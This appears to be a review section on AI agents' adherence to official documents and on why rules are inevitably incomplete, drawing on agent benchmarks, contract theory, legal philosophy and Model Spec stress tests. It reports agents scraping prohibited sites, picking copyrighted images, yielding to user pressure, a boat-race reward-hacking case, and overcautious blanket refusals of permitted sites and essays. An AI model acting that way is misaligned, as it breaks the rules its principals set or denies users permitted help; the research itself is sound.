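A much larger study found the opposite for a different kind of text. In *SCRAPEBENCH*, Imperial, Slate and Kolt (2026) told agents to scrape (automatically copy) the front pages of popular websites. Of the 1,895 sites, 1,626 prohibit this in their terms of service or in robots.txt, a file that lists what automated programs may fetch. These are private rules, not official documents, but breaking them can be a breach of contract. When simply told to scrape the page, five of the six agents complied with the prohibition on under 5% of the sites that had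 one, and Grok 4.20 complied on 11%. When the researchers pasted the terms and the robots.txt file into the prompt, compliance rose to 83.6% for Claude Opus 4.6, 75.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 73.9% for GPT-5.2, but Qwen3 Max stayed at 2.9%.

How the agents received the rules greatly affected whether they complied. When the prompt contained only links to the rules, GPT-5.2 opened the robots.txt file every time and the terms 83% of the time, but it complied on 14.2% of the sites. Agents gave explanations for 535 of the violations that Imperial and colleagues sampled. In about 70% of these explanations, the agent had found nothing against scraping in robots.txt and disregarded the terms. In another 18.5%, it had misread the terms as permission. Many of the violations were therefore failures of interpretation by agents that had looked for a rule.

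Pasting in the rules helps a lot here and little with EU law, plausibly because terms of service often prohibit scraping by name, and scraping is what the user has asked for. An article on data protection is more general, so the agent has to work out that a particular setting in a particular tool would breach it. Another possible reason is that the models differ. Gemini 2.5 Flash is older and smaller than the agents that improved most. If the first explanation is right, supplying the text will help most with specific prohibitions and less with the broad duties that make up much of the law.

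A high compliance score can also be misleading, because a model can earn one by refusing almost every request. When users told Claude Opus 4.6 to ignore the terms, it refused to scrape 99.7% of the sites that prohibit scraping, but also 98.5% of the 269 sites that do not. With the documents pasted in and no instruction to ignore the terms, it refused 83.6% of the sites that prohibit scraping and only 8.2% of the others, which is much closer to following the rules.

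Imperial and colleagues asked 180 participants to decide for each site whether to press a button that would scrape it. Given the plain instruction, they declined on 48.9% of the prohibited sites, far more often than the agents did. (The paper's abstract calls the human and AI compliance rates comparable, which doesn't fit these numbers.) But the participants also declined on 38.9% of the sites with no prohibition. They were more cautious than the agents, and only slightly better at telling the two kinds of site apart.

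*Copyright-Bench* (Hui, Bloomfield and Kolt, 2026) tests whether agents avoid copyrighted pictures when choosing one for a website, a piece of merchandise or a pitch to investors. Half of the 200 pictures were in the public domain and half were under copyright. The researchers matched the two groups for content and quality, so the only reliable way to tell them apart was to read the copyright notice in each picture's information file. They tested 11 models released between May 2024 and December 2025, and 176 people. The table shows the share of attempts that ended with a copyrighted picture, averaged over the three tasks.

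| | No mention of copyright | Told to respect copyright | Told not to worry about licences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 38% | 11% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2 | 40% | 13% | 26% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 50% | 25% | 66% |
| People | 36% | 2% | 48% |

An agent that chose at random would break the rule about half the time. Without a reminder, Llama 4 Scout did no better than that, and the others did only a little better. A short reminder greatly improved compliance, and Hui and colleagues conclude that the agents were able to comply all along. In about 45 of the 100 violations they examined, the agent had never opened the file with the copyright notice. In about 25 others, it had seen the notice but then assumed that the user already had permission or mixed up the pictures.

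Oddly, all seven models that are available only through their developers, including Claude and GPT-5.2, broke the rule less often when the user told them not to worry about licences than when nobody mentioned licences. Perhaps any mention of licences prompts them to check. The four models with downloadable weights broke it more often when told not to worry, as people did.

Unlike these studies, which vary the reminder, *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) varies the rule itself. Twelve models played a company's purchasing assistant and had to pick a supplier of toner cartridges. An invented state regulation in the system prompt concerned suppliers with an environmental certificate. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200, and the cheapest uncertified one charged $2,800. The researchers worded the regulation in three ways, combined each wording with four levels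 of enforcement, and ran each combination 25 times. Under identical conditions, the models' overall compliance ranged from 43.5% to 89.5%.

When the prompt used the word "requires" for the regulation on certified suppliers and mentioned no penalty, ten of the twelve models complied every time. Some of them complied less often when a small penalty was added. With a $2,400 fine and an audit described as unlikely, compliance fell from 100% to 34% for Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% for Gemma 4. Gemini went back to 100% when the fine was large and the audit likely. Okamoto and colleagues compare the drop with a study of daycare centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine, apparently because they treated it as a price. A developer who pastes a whole statute into a prompt, penalties included, could see a similar drop in compliance.

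The effect of wording is harder to interpret. The neutral version of the prompt said only that the state had "enacted an environmental regulation covering purchases over $1k", without saying what the regulation required. Compliance fell to 32% for Gemma 4 and 19% for GLM 4.7 Flash with this wording. The third version said that certified suppliers were not mandatory, yet an agent that chose a cheaper supplier still counted as noncompliant. The overall range of 43.5% to 89.5% includes these cases, so it partly measures how often models do more than the text requires.

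Pressure from users had a clearer effect. With the neutral wording and a small fine, an urgent deadline reduced compliance to 9% or less in every model, although a few, such as Grok 4.1 Fast at 8%, were already about that low. Adding an instruction to obey all laws whatever the user said restored full compliance only in Qwen 3.5 Flash. Most violations were easy to spot, since 96% came with an explanation that mentioned the regulation.

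### Curricula

The studies of curricula are smaller and measure something less specific than adherence. *Assessing the Pedagogical Readiness of Large Language Models as AI Tutors* (Acharya, Bharati and colleagues, 2026) tested four models that were current in 2024 and 2025 (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Qwen3-235B and Kimi K2). The science and mathematics questions, for grades 5 to 10, came from textbooks that Nepal's Curriculum Development Centre had approved. People familiar with the Nepalese curriculum marked each answer pass or fail on seven points, including factual correctness, clarity and whether its examples would make sense to a child in Nepal.

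GPT-4o passed 97.6% of these checks overall, Claude Sonnet 4 97.4%, Qwen3-235B 95.3% and Kimi K2 90.8%. These averages include some weak spots. Kimi K2 reached the correct solution 95% of the time but explained it clearly only 78% of the time, and in grade 5 mathematics nearly four in ten of its answers failed on local relevance. Across all the models, grade 5 mathematics had the lowest score of any subject and year. The mathematics was easy, so the difficulty was presumably in explaining it to ten-year-olds.

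Most of these points concern good teaching in general. An answer counted as factually correct if it was accurate "against the Nepalese curriculum or scientific consensus", so correct science from a later school year could pass. The clarity check might catch some of these answers, because it asked for language suited to the grade. Acharya and colleagues also don't report how many questions they used or how many people marked the answers, so small differences between models can't be assessed.

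*Pustak AI* (Sharma, Naik and colleagues, 2025) introduces NCERT-QA, a set of 739 questions from the exercises in India's national English and science textbooks for grades 6 to 8. It is named after the council that publishes the books. The reference answers came from public websites, and the team checked by hand that they were appropriate. Llama 4 Scout then answered the questions without seeing the textbook. It scored 0.32 in English and 0.47 in science on F1, where 1 is a perfect match with the reference answer. It scored 0.89 on SQuAD, a standard set of questions about Wikipedia articles.

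Sharma and colleagues conclude that a model needs the curriculum's own text. This is almost true by definition for the English questions. One depends on a story in which a boy's cat seems to be playing with a doll that turns out to be a tiny man, and nobody could answer it without reading the story. The science result is more informative, but it may depend a lot on phrasing. A different score, which compares the meanings of answers rather than matching them closely, gave 0.88 for science and 0.92 for SQuAD. The model's science answers were apparently close in meaning to the reference answers but worded differently.

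The team also measured "faithfulness" to the textbook as the share of the words in an answer that appear in the chapter:

faithfulness = |words in answer ∩ words in chapter| / |words in answer|

This measure takes little compute, but it would give a score of 1 to a sentence copied from the wrong paragraph and a lower score to a good explanation in simpler words, which is usually the better answer for a teacher. Neither study checks lesson plans against the syllabus.

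### Whether the document was right for the case

An adherence score takes as given D(s), the set of actions that the document supports. If a guideline recommends the wrong drug for a patient, a model that recommends that drug still scores a point.

Most of these tests also avoid situations where the document might be wrong or incomplete. Chen and colleagues generated their patients from the guidelines, so the guideline text always contains everything needed for the decision. Tan and colleagues wrote each conversation to fit an existing recommendation. Hui and colleagues made sure a lawful picture was always available and left out situations where a fair use defence would be plausible. Imperial and colleagues dropped websites that allow scraping under certain conditions. These choices are reasonable if the aim is a clear right answer, but a model could score 100% on all of these tests without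 encountering a gap in the document.

Real patient records do contain justified departures from guidelines. Unell and colleagues considered using the treatments that patients had actually received as the correct answers, but decided against it because treatment decisions also reflect patients' preferences, the availability of drugs, hospital policies and the doctors' own experience. The treatment given is therefore often a poor guide to what the guideline says. Their choice makes sense for measuring adherence, but it means that a justified departure counts as an error.

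Outdated documents can cause a similar problem. Tan and colleagues left out guidelines that the publisher had marked as archived, but where a website gave no status, they kept everything published since 2015. A model would lose a point for giving newer and better advice than an old guideline.

To find out whether the document was right, researchers would need either clinicians' assessments of each reply, made without consulting the guideline, or a record of what later happened to the patient. None of the three medical studies collected either. Their scores therefore don't distinguish a model that gets 60% because it forgets to ask about kidney disease from one that gets 60% because it asks what the patient wants before recommending anything.

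## Can any document settle every case in advance?

A model can follow a document only where the document has an answer, and economists and legal philosophers have long argued that no text covers every case. Programmers have since tested this in practice by turning official texts into code, which forces them to decide whatever the text leaves open.

### Incomplete contracts

Economists study this problem in cases where one person, the principal, hires another, the agent. Ideally the two would sign a complete contingent contract, which fixes the agent's reward for every action in every possible state of the world. An agent who pursued only the reward would then do what the principal wanted.

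People almost never write such contracts. Nobody can think of every contingency, and drafting terms for the foreseeable ones takes time and money. A court could not verify some of the facts that matter to the parties. The parties may also leave a term open on purpose, because they expect to renegotiate when they know more or because a judge will be better informed later. Even a contract that looks complete may have gaps. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) gives the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, which covers neither a hurricane that destroys the crop nor peas that arrive rotten.

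Some economists dispute the theory. Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole showed in 1999 that parties who cannot describe future events can sometimes do as well as they would with a complete contract. They need to foresee the possible payoffs and agree on a procedure for describing the event once it happens. But that procedure runs after the event, so the result gives little support to the idea that a document can contain all its answers in advance.

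Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply the theory to AI. In reinforcement learning, a reward function gives a value to each action in each situation, so it serves as the contract, and its designers face most of the same limits. OpenAI once rewarded a system for the points it scored in a boat-racing video game. The system learned to circle a group of targets, collecting points, and never finished the race. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield consider such errors "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

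In contract theory, Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom showed in 1991 that rewarding the measurable part of a job can draw effort away from the rest. If a teacher's pay depends on test scores, the teacher may spend more time on test preparation and less on creative problem-solving, and a fixed salary may work better. A developer who scores models against guidelines could make the same mistake. With the invented recommendation about drug A, it is easy to check whether a model respects the 12-week threshold and hard to check whether it discusses the risks well, so heavy training on the threshold could make the discussion worse.

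Incomplete contracts between people still work fairly well. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield explain this with the example of a robot that learns to carry boxes across an empty room. When a vase later stands in its path, the robot knocks it over because its reward depends only on boxes. A person hired to carry the boxes would walk around the vase, even if her contract didn't mention it. Courts and custom add implied terms to what the parties wrote, and she knows that if she broke the vase, she could have to pay for it, damage her reputation, or at least feel guilty.

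Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that writing these norms into the machine is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the norms depend so much on context. For example, if the boxes contain equipment that trauma patients urgently need, nobody would mind a broken vase, unless the patients believe that breaking it will anger the gods. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will instead have to learn to predict which actions a community would condemn.

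The vase example is a little dated. A current language model would probably plan a route around the vase without being told to, because its training text contains plenty about breakages. This fits the conjecture rather well, since the missing term comes from outside the reward the designer wrote.

Stanczak, Meade and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, extend the argument to language models. The developer or user is the principal, the model is the agent, and the reward function again forms part of the contract. Developers often estimate this function from people's choices between pairs of answers. For a prompt *x* and two answers *y*₁ and *y*₂, the usual formula for the probability that a person prefers the first is

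P(*y*₁ preferred) = exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) / [exp *r*(*x*, *y*₁) + exp *r*(*x*, *y*₂)]

where *r* is the reward. Training adjusts *r* until the formula fits the recorded choices. But people can compare only a limited number of answers, while *r* gives a score to every possible one, so most of its scores are extrapolations. A model may learn to write long answers, for example, because length raised the score in training even where it didn't help anyone. A model may also recommend a bar for the evening in a region that prohibits alcohol.

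Stanczak and colleagues look for remedies in the institutions that help people cope with incomplete contracts. They suggest collections of social norms, methods from welfare economics for balancing the preferences of different groups, and written constitutions for models. They deliberately leave out the technical details, so the paper is a research agenda and doesn't show that these remedies would work. They also warn that taking the contract metaphor too literally could lead designers to concentrate on completing the contract instead of letting the people a model affects help decide what it should aim for.

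### Open texture

Contract theory is mostly about foresight and cost. The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart added a point about language, first in a 1958 article and then in *The Concept of Law* (1961). A rule that bans vehicles from a park clearly bans cars, but it is less clear whether it bans bicycles, roller skates or a child's electric toy car. Hart called this feature of general words their open texture.

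A longer definition of "vehicle" would settle more cases, but not all of them. Hart argued that lawmakers cannot foresee every combination of facts, and that this also leaves their aims unsettled. A council that bans vehicles to keep a park peaceful has probably never weighed that peace against a child's enjoyment of a toy car. When a child brings one to the park, someone has to choose between them for the first time. Hart still thought rules were useful, because most cases are plain.

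The American legal philosopher Lon Fuller doubted that the plain cases were so plain. He imagined a group that wants to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is certainly a vehicle, but it seems odd to say that the rule forbids the memorial. Hart's toy car illustrates interpretive ambiguity, where reasonable readers apply the same words differently. Fuller's truck is closer to a gap, because the words clearly exclude something that sensible people would probably allow. Reading the rule more carefully will not help a model with either problem.

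Ronald Dworkin, another American philosopher, objected that judges in hard cases are still bound by the principles behind the law, so there is usually a right answer to find. Even if he is correct, the answer depends on principles that the text may not state, so the document can be incomplete even if the law is not.

Drafters can choose how much to settle in advance. A rule, in the narrow legal sense, fixes the outcome beforehand, as a speed limit of 55 miles per hour does. A standard, such as a duty to drive at a reasonable speed, leaves much of the decision to whoever applies it. The legal economist Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that rules take more work to write than standards but less to apply. Precise rules are therefore worth the effort when the same situation comes up often, while standards suit rare or varied situations.

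A precise rule also covers some cases it should not and misses others it should cover. The 12-week threshold in the recommendation about drug A is a rule. It is easy to apply, but it treats a patient at 11 weeks differently from one at 13, perhaps for no medical reason. The instruction to discuss the risks is a standard. Doctors can adapt it to the patient, but they may disagree about whether a particular conversation was enough. A model might apply standards with little effort, which would weaken Kaplow's case for rules, but the developer would still have to do the harder work of checking whether it applied them well.

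### What a default rule can and cannot do

A document can avoid silence entirely if it says that whatever it does not forbid is allowed. Let *A*(*s*) be all the actions available in situation *s* and *F*(*s*) the ones that the document forbids. The set of supported actions is then

*D*(*s*) = *A*(*s*) \ *F*(*s*)

which means everything available except what is forbidden. Every action now has a status, including actions that nobody thought of. In this formal sense the document is complete, and it needs only one extra sentence.

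The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that the law has no gap where it is silent, because an act that the law gives no reason against is legally permitted by definition. He thought gaps arise where the law is vague, or where its reasons conflict and it does not settle which prevails. Carlos Alchourrón and Eugenio Bulygin had already pointed out in *Normative Systems* (1971) that "permitted" is ambiguous. If it means only that no norm forbids the act, it is trivially true that whatever is not forbidden is permitted. If it means that the law grants permission, that rule is a substantive choice that a legal system may or may not have made.

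This reply is correct as far as it goes. A prohibition-based law with a default rule gives a model a usable answer in many cases the legislature never considered. It also gives people some protection, because nobody can punish them under a prohibition that doesn't exist.

But completeness in this sense does not make the answers good. The box-carrying contract does not forbid breaking vases, so under the default rule the robot may break them. The rule does not help with open texture either, since a park keeper has to decide whether a toy car is a vehicle before working out whether it belongs in *F*(*s*). If one provision requires an action and another forbids it, permitting everything else does not resolve the conflict. The default rule also leaves a model with a vast number of permitted answers and no guidance on which one to give.

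The choice of default can also change the answer. Suppose a patient has had back pain for eight weeks, and the recommendation about drug A doesn't cover this patient. A doctor may prescribe the drug if everything the guideline doesn't forbid is allowed, but not if only what it recommends is allowed. Both defaults make the guideline complete, but they give opposite answers, so a developer who picks one is adding medical policy to the guideline. A reward function learned from people's choices is complete in the same limited way, since it scores every answer whether or not anyone would endorse the score.

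### Encoding the British Nationality Act

In July and August 1983 Fariba Sadri, a student, translated about 50 of the 73 pages of the British Nationality Act 1981 into logic, without help from a legal expert. Sergot, Sadri and colleagues describe the work in *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program* (1986). They wrote the rules for Prolog, a programming language based on logic. Under one rule, slightly simplified, a person is a British citizen if they were born in the United Kingdom on or after the day the Act took effect and had a parent who was a citizen or settled there at the time of the birth. The translation came to about 500 rules. A self-contained part of about 150 ran on a small computer of the time and could explain its conclusions.

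The Act uses phrases the program needed defined, such as "good character" and "sufficient knowledge of English", without defining them. The program assumed that such conditions held and included these assumptions in its answers, for example that Peter is a citizen if he is of good character. This makes the assumptions clear, but a person still has to decide whether the conditions are met, which is the harder task.

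Elsewhere the encoders made the decision themselves. The program needed a date on which a person acquires citizenship by birth, but the Act does not state one. They chose the day of birth for most people and the day of discovery for abandoned babies, whose exact date of birth may be unknown. They admitted that the Act's wording pointed to the day of birth for these babies too. Where the Act let a minister extend a time limit from twelve months to six years, they wrote a second rule that applied only if the minister decided to extend it.

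Some phrases stood for many rules. The Act refers to people who would have become citizens "but for" having died or given up their citizenship. Working out what would have happened to a dead person is open-ended, so the encoders assumed that the drafters meant something narrower and wrote a separate set of rules for people who had died. They found this extremely tedious, and noted that the drafters had used the phrase to avoid writing such a list.

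The abandoned babies also exposed a problem with default rules. The program mostly treated any statement it could not prove as false, a convention known as the closed-world assumption. This worked well for exceptions, because someone who cannot be shown to fall under an exception usually doesn't. But the Act presumes that an abandoned newborn has a qualifying parent "unless the contrary is shown". If nobody knows who the parents are, the program cannot prove that either of them qualifies, so it concludes that neither does. It then counts this conclusion as showing the contrary and refuses the baby citizenship, although the presumption is meant to grant it.

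Sergot and colleagues got around this by having the program ask the user about the parents' status, and only after both parents had been identified. They also noticed a case that the drafters seem to have missed. If the parents are found later and neither qualifies, the reason for the child's citizenship no longer applies, but the Act has no provision for withdrawing that citizenship.

Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities and imprecise passages than they had expected, and they could usually tell which reading the drafters intended. This counts against the idea that statutes are full of unclear passages, but it is not strong evidence about official documents in general. They chose the Act partly because it was relatively self-contained and, in 1983, had no case law. They tested the program on only a limited number of cases and left out parts of the Act, including some decisions at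 a minister's discretion. Because only one group encoded the Act, nobody could tell whether another group would have read it the same way.

Medical texts have caused more trouble. In the early 2000s the European research project Protocure translated an American protocol for jaundice in newborns and a Dutch protocol for type 2 diabetes into a formal language. Doctors already used both, but translating them revealed ambiguous terms, missing information and inconsistencies. Researchers still translate guidelines into logic, but they now use a language model to do it, as in VerClin.

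### When several people encode the same rule

A speed limit looks like the easiest law to automate, because a driver either exceeds it or doesn't. Researchers from Samford University and West Point, the US military academy, tested this with 52 programmers. Ars Technica's *Four academics conduct an "experiment in the law as algorithm"* (2013) identifies the programmers as third-year computer science students at West Point. The students received the speeds a Toyota Prius recorded on a commute of about an hour and the speed limits on the route. Each had two weeks to write a program that issued mock tickets.

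*Strict-ish liability?*, the Oxford Uehiro Centre's commentary on the experiment, reports that the results ranged from no tickets to one for every reading above the limit, which meant more than 500 for a single drive. The law did not specify whether a run of consecutive readings was one offence or many, or whether a longer period of speeding was worse. A police officer with a speed gun takes one reading, so these questions rarely come up. The students also had to decide whether to tolerate small excesses, as officers usually do. On hills, the car exceeded the limit even with cruise control set exactly to it.

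The law is only one source of the spread. The researchers told one group to implement the letter of the law and gave another a detailed specification, which an attorney and a computer scientist had checked. These different instructions naturally led to different programs, and none of the students had legal training. The specification reduced the disagreement within its group but did not eliminate it. A more detailed document evidently helps, but one detailed enough to make every program agree would have to answer questions that the legislature never considered.

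The Uehiro Centre's commentary distinguishes a program that gets the facts wrong from one that gets the facts right in a case where discretion would be better. It suggests that legislatures may pass strict laws assuming, or even hoping, that some violations will go undetected. If so, a program that catches every violation applies the text perfectly but changes the policy. The students apparently saw this problem. When the researchers asked whether they would want to drive on roads policed by their own programs, all said no except one, who wanted a secret exemption for herself, according to Robohub's *We Robot Conference* (2013). The researchers recommended that someone with the authority to make rules should make the decisions otherwise left to programmers.

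Escher, Bilik and colleagues (2024), in *Code-ifying the Law*, tested whether it helps to include someone with legal training on the programming team. Nine of their 15 teams had only computer scientists, and six paired a computer scientist with an upper-level law student. Each team had up to five hours to write a program that told people whether bankruptcy would cancel their debts. The teams worked from an excerpt of the US Bankruptcy Code that lists debts that survive bankruptcy, including child support, debts from fraud and certain educational debts, but makes an exception for educational debts that would cause "undue hardship".

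Part of this text is a rule in the narrow sense. Courts agree that each debt needs its own assessment, so a person's child support payments have no bearing on a separate medical bill. Undue hardship is a standard, which judges have discretion in applying. The theory predicts trouble mainly with the standard.

The teams had trouble with both. Several thought the excerpt let a fraudster escape all debts by taking out a student loan. One pair found this odd but decided they had read the text correctly. Another participant looked up "dependents", found a definition from tax law, and did not realise that bankruptcy law defines the word differently. Most of the finished programs gave incorrect legal advice and made the law look stricter than it is, even when a law student had helped. The participants did not notice these errors.

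Most of these mistakes came from the readers rather than the document. The participants were students working quickly, and Escher and colleagues caution against applying the results to large companies with long experience of legal software. Tax software, for instance, has had decades of revision. But the study shows that disagreement between encoders cannot by itself measure how incomplete a text is, because people also misread the parts that are settled.

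Undue hardship is different because the statute does not define it, so even careful reading would not have been enough. US courts have filled the gap in two ways. Most federal appeals courts require debtors to prove that they could not maintain a minimal standard of living while repaying, that this is likely to last, and that they have tried in good faith to repay. The other approach is more lenient and lets judges weigh all the relevant circumstances. A program that predicts the outcome must therefore account for which court will hear the case, which is not mentioned in the excerpt. Some of the computer scientists found the courts' tests while searching online but left them out of their programs because they thought they should keep to the words of the statute.

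## How much ambiguity and incompleteness has been measured?

Language models can apply the same rule to thousands of cases, so researchers can use them to measure disagreement on a much larger scale than with teams of programmers. The numbers come mainly from two 2025 studies of principles that AI developers wrote for their own models. One study examined OpenAI's Model Spec, and the other examined Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude. Neither tested a curriculum, a clinical guideline or a statute, so their results apply to official documents only by analogy.

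### Forcing a choice between values

In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for requests that no answer could fully satisfy. They started with 3,307 values that earlier researchers had identified in Claude's conversations and drew 150,000 random pairs. For each pair, a language model wrote a request that set the two values against each other. These requests were often mild, so the model also wrote two more versions of each, both from a user who strongly favored one of the two values. After removing refusals and unfinished output, the team had more than 410,000 requests, about 300,000 of which were different enough to count separately.

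One request is about whether an internet company that serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas should charge the poor areas less. This sets social equity against business effectiveness. Claude Opus 4's response strongly favored the lower price, while GPT-4.1's stressed profit.

Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. To score the answers, Claude Opus 4 first wrote seven sample strategies for each value, from extreme opposition (0) to extreme support (6). A model then matched each answer to the closest strategy. The disagreement on a request is the standard deviation of the models' scores, taken for whichever value divides them more:

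disagreement = max(SD of scores for value 1, SD of scores for value 2)

Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement of 1.5 or more as high. Twelve scores split evenly between 5 and 2 would just reach this level. At least two models differed significantly on more than 220,000 of the 300,000 requests, and most of the models did on more than 70,000. These totals don't show how often ordinary users meet such cases, because the team designed the requests to cause trouble.

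### How disagreement relates to breaches of the Model Spec

Claude and GPT may disagree simply because different companies trained them, so the next test used five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same specification, the Model Spec. Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each received the whole Model Spec, a request and one answer, and judged whether the answer complied. An answer failed if at least two of the three judges rated it non-compliant or ambiguous.

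The researchers were most interested in requests that all five models failed. They reasoned that if a clear specification allows a good answer, five varied attempts should usually include one. When all five fail, the specification may be at fault. The table gives results for 1,000 requests from each group.

| Requests | At least one model failed | All five failed |
|---|---|---|
| Random sample of the trade-off requests | 23.9% | 1.1% |
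| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the five OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

Zhang and colleagues report that breaches are 5 to 13 times as frequent when disagreement is high. This range seems to combine two comparisons. The lower figure comes from rates of 5.1% and 1.1%, a ratio of 4.6. The higher one comes from sorting requests by how much the OpenAI models disagreed. All five models failed on 9.7% of high-disagreement requests and 0.7% of low-disagreement requests, a ratio of over 13. Both figures describe unanimous failure, not the overall rate of breaches, and both include answers that the judges found ambiguous rather than in breach.

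The table also suggests that most of the failures came from the models rather than the Model Spec. Among the requests that divided the OpenAI models, 77% had at least one answer that passed and at least one that failed. In these cases the Model Spec evidently allowed an answer the judges accepted, but some of the models didn't give it. Only the 5.1% of requests on which all five models failed point fairly directly to a problem in the document, and even there the models could all have made the same mistake.

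When the researchers read the flagged requests, they found conflicts and interpretive ambiguity. The Model Spec tells a model to assume that users mean well, and it also restricts dangerous information, but it doesn't list every dangerous topic. If a request might come from a legitimate researcher, a judge can fault the model whether it helps or refuses. On a pricing question like the one above, one OpenAI model emphasised fairness and another emphasised the market. The judges decided that both had breached the instruction to take an objective point of view, but the Model Spec doesn't make clear what an objective answer would be.

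The researchers also count it as a defect when very different answers all pass. For example, all five OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. This is a weaker kind of incompleteness, because a document can reasonably permit several answers without ranking them.

A search for high disagreement between models can also miss a problem if the models all behave alike. For example, all five models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. Zhang and colleagues consider this a breach, because the Model Spec says that no topic is off limits and tells the model to help with a similar request from a tobacco company. Someone else might think that the rules on factual accuracy justify the refusal.

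The judges often disagreed. Across 5,000 answers, Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48.1%, Gemini 2.5 Pro 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Each pair of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers, and Fleiss' kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa for more than two raters, was 0.42. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote one. The o3 judge passed it because everything in it was correct. Claude failed it because leaving out two well-established theories made it inaccurate. The Model Spec calls for factual accuracy but does not specify whether an omission can breach it.

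If one judge's objection is enough for an answer to fail, all five models failed on 49.4% of the high-disagreement requests, instead of the headline 9.7%. The apparent number of defects in the Model Spec therefore depends heavily on who judges and how the researchers combine the verdicts. In a blog post about the study, Zhang and colleagues say that they used mostly Claude models to measure disagreement, and that the models' other training may explain part of what they measured.

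### A panel of reasonable interpreters

He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025), in *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, tested one rule at a time. They rewrote 56 of Anthropic's principles as requirements, such as "Your response must minimize overall threats to humanity," and had interpreters judge, yes or no, whether an answer complied with each rule. They call an interpreter reasonable if it relies on the text, has legal or practical grounds for its approach, and reasons consistently. They used two panels to approximate reasonable interpreters. One consisted of five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, and the other was Qwen2.5-32B under twelve different instructions for reading a rule.

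They measured disagreement by entropy, which is 0 when everyone gives the same verdict and, for a yes-or-no question, 1 when the panel splits evenly. For a scenario *s*,

H(*s*) = −Σ P(*y*) log₂ P(*y*)

where *y* is a verdict, P(*y*) is the share of interpreters who give it, and the sum runs over both verdicts. If four of five interpreters say that an answer complies, the entropy is

H = −(0.8 × log₂ 0.8) − (0.2 × log₂ 0.2) ≈ 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72

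A split of three to two gives 0.97. Averaging over many scenarios gives the entropy of the rule.

The scenarios came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. The researchers set aside 5,000 English conversations for their main tests and used 1,000 of them to compare all 56 rules. On 20 of the rules, the five models disagreed in more than half of the scenarios. They disagreed most on a rule that an answer must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and related protections. All five agreed in only 6% of the scenarios for that rule, and the average entropy was 0.81.

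Some of this disagreement is probably about relevance. An answer that helps a user with a spreadsheet doesn't recognise anybody's right to equality, but nobody would expect it to. The judges could only answer yes or no, so a model that applied the rule literally would answer no, and one that treated it as irrelevant would probably answer yes. The same problem would arise with an official document if a developer tested every answer against every provision.

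The choice of panel also greatly affects the measured entropy. When Qwen2.5-32B applied the equality rule under different reading instructions, entropy never rose above about 0.03, which would make the text almost perfectly clear, yet the same text appeared very ambiguous with the other panel. Entropy therefore can't show how ambiguous the words are in themselves, only how ambiguous they are to a particular set of readers.

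### Legal canons as prompts

Courts have long tried to limit this kind of disagreement with canons of construction, which are conventions for reading legal texts. He and colleagues adapted theirs from *Reading Law* (2012), by the American judge Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner. In one prompt, they tell the judge to follow the ordinary meaning of the words and ignore any wider purpose. In another, they tell it to serve the rule's purpose, even if that means departing from the literal text. Under "negative implication", a list excludes whatever it doesn't mention. Under "harmonisation", the parts of a rule should fit together, and under "surplus meaning", every word should add to the meaning.

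The researchers tried all twelve prompts with the five models on the five rules the models had disagreed about most. The table shows the average entropy without a canon and the lowest average with any canon.

| What the rule requires of an answer | No canon | Best canon |
|---|---|---|
| Recognise universal equality | 0.81 | 0.55 (negative implication) |
| Desire only humanity's benefit | 0.76 | 0.57 (surplus meaning) |
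| Be flexible and prefer human control | 0.64 | 0.43 (negative implication) |
| Make few assumptions about the user | 0.59 | 0.40 (purpose or harmonisation) |
| Be cautious | 0.56 | 0.42 (harmonisation) |

The best canon reduced entropy by a quarter to a third, which is useful but leaves a lot of disagreement. No canon was best for every rule, and a few slightly increased entropy. Reading for purpose, for instance, raised it from 0.64 to 0.66 for the rule on human control. A developer would therefore have to test the canons on each rule. The table also somewhat overstates the benefit because it shows only the best of twelve attempts.

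### Rewriting the rules

The other remedy was to change the text. In the simpler version, a small Qwen model received a rule and three scenarios on which the interpreters had disagreed, and wrote ten revisions of the rule. Qwen2.5-32B applied each revision under the twelve reading instructions, and the software kept the one with the lowest average entropy. This loop stopped after ten rounds, or sooner if the improvement fell below 0.01. A second version trained the rewriting model by reinforcement learning, with a reward for agreement and a smaller one for staying close to the original wording.

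He and colleagues applied this to the five rules that had produced the most disagreement between reading instructions. The rules' original entropies ranged from 0.27 to 0.41. Among the revisions that most of the seven human annotators judged to have kept the meaning, the best lowered entropy to between 0.02 and 0.10 on the 5,000 held-out scenarios.

Agreement can be easy to reach if a rule requires less. One original rule required an answer to "discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty. The revision only forbids an answer to "promote or condone" them, and the rule's entropy fell from 0.27 to 0.03. Help with a spreadsheet now complies under any reading, but so would a neutral answer to someone wondering whether torture is acceptable. The researchers acknowledge that the revision changed this rule's meaning.

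The simpler loop could stray much further from a rule's original meaning. It turned a rule about minimising long-term risks for humanity into one requiring "at least one original, sustainable, and safety-promoting song or rhyme". It is fairly easy to agree on whether an answer contains a song, but the annotators rejected this revision. The researchers recommend human review at the end of the process.

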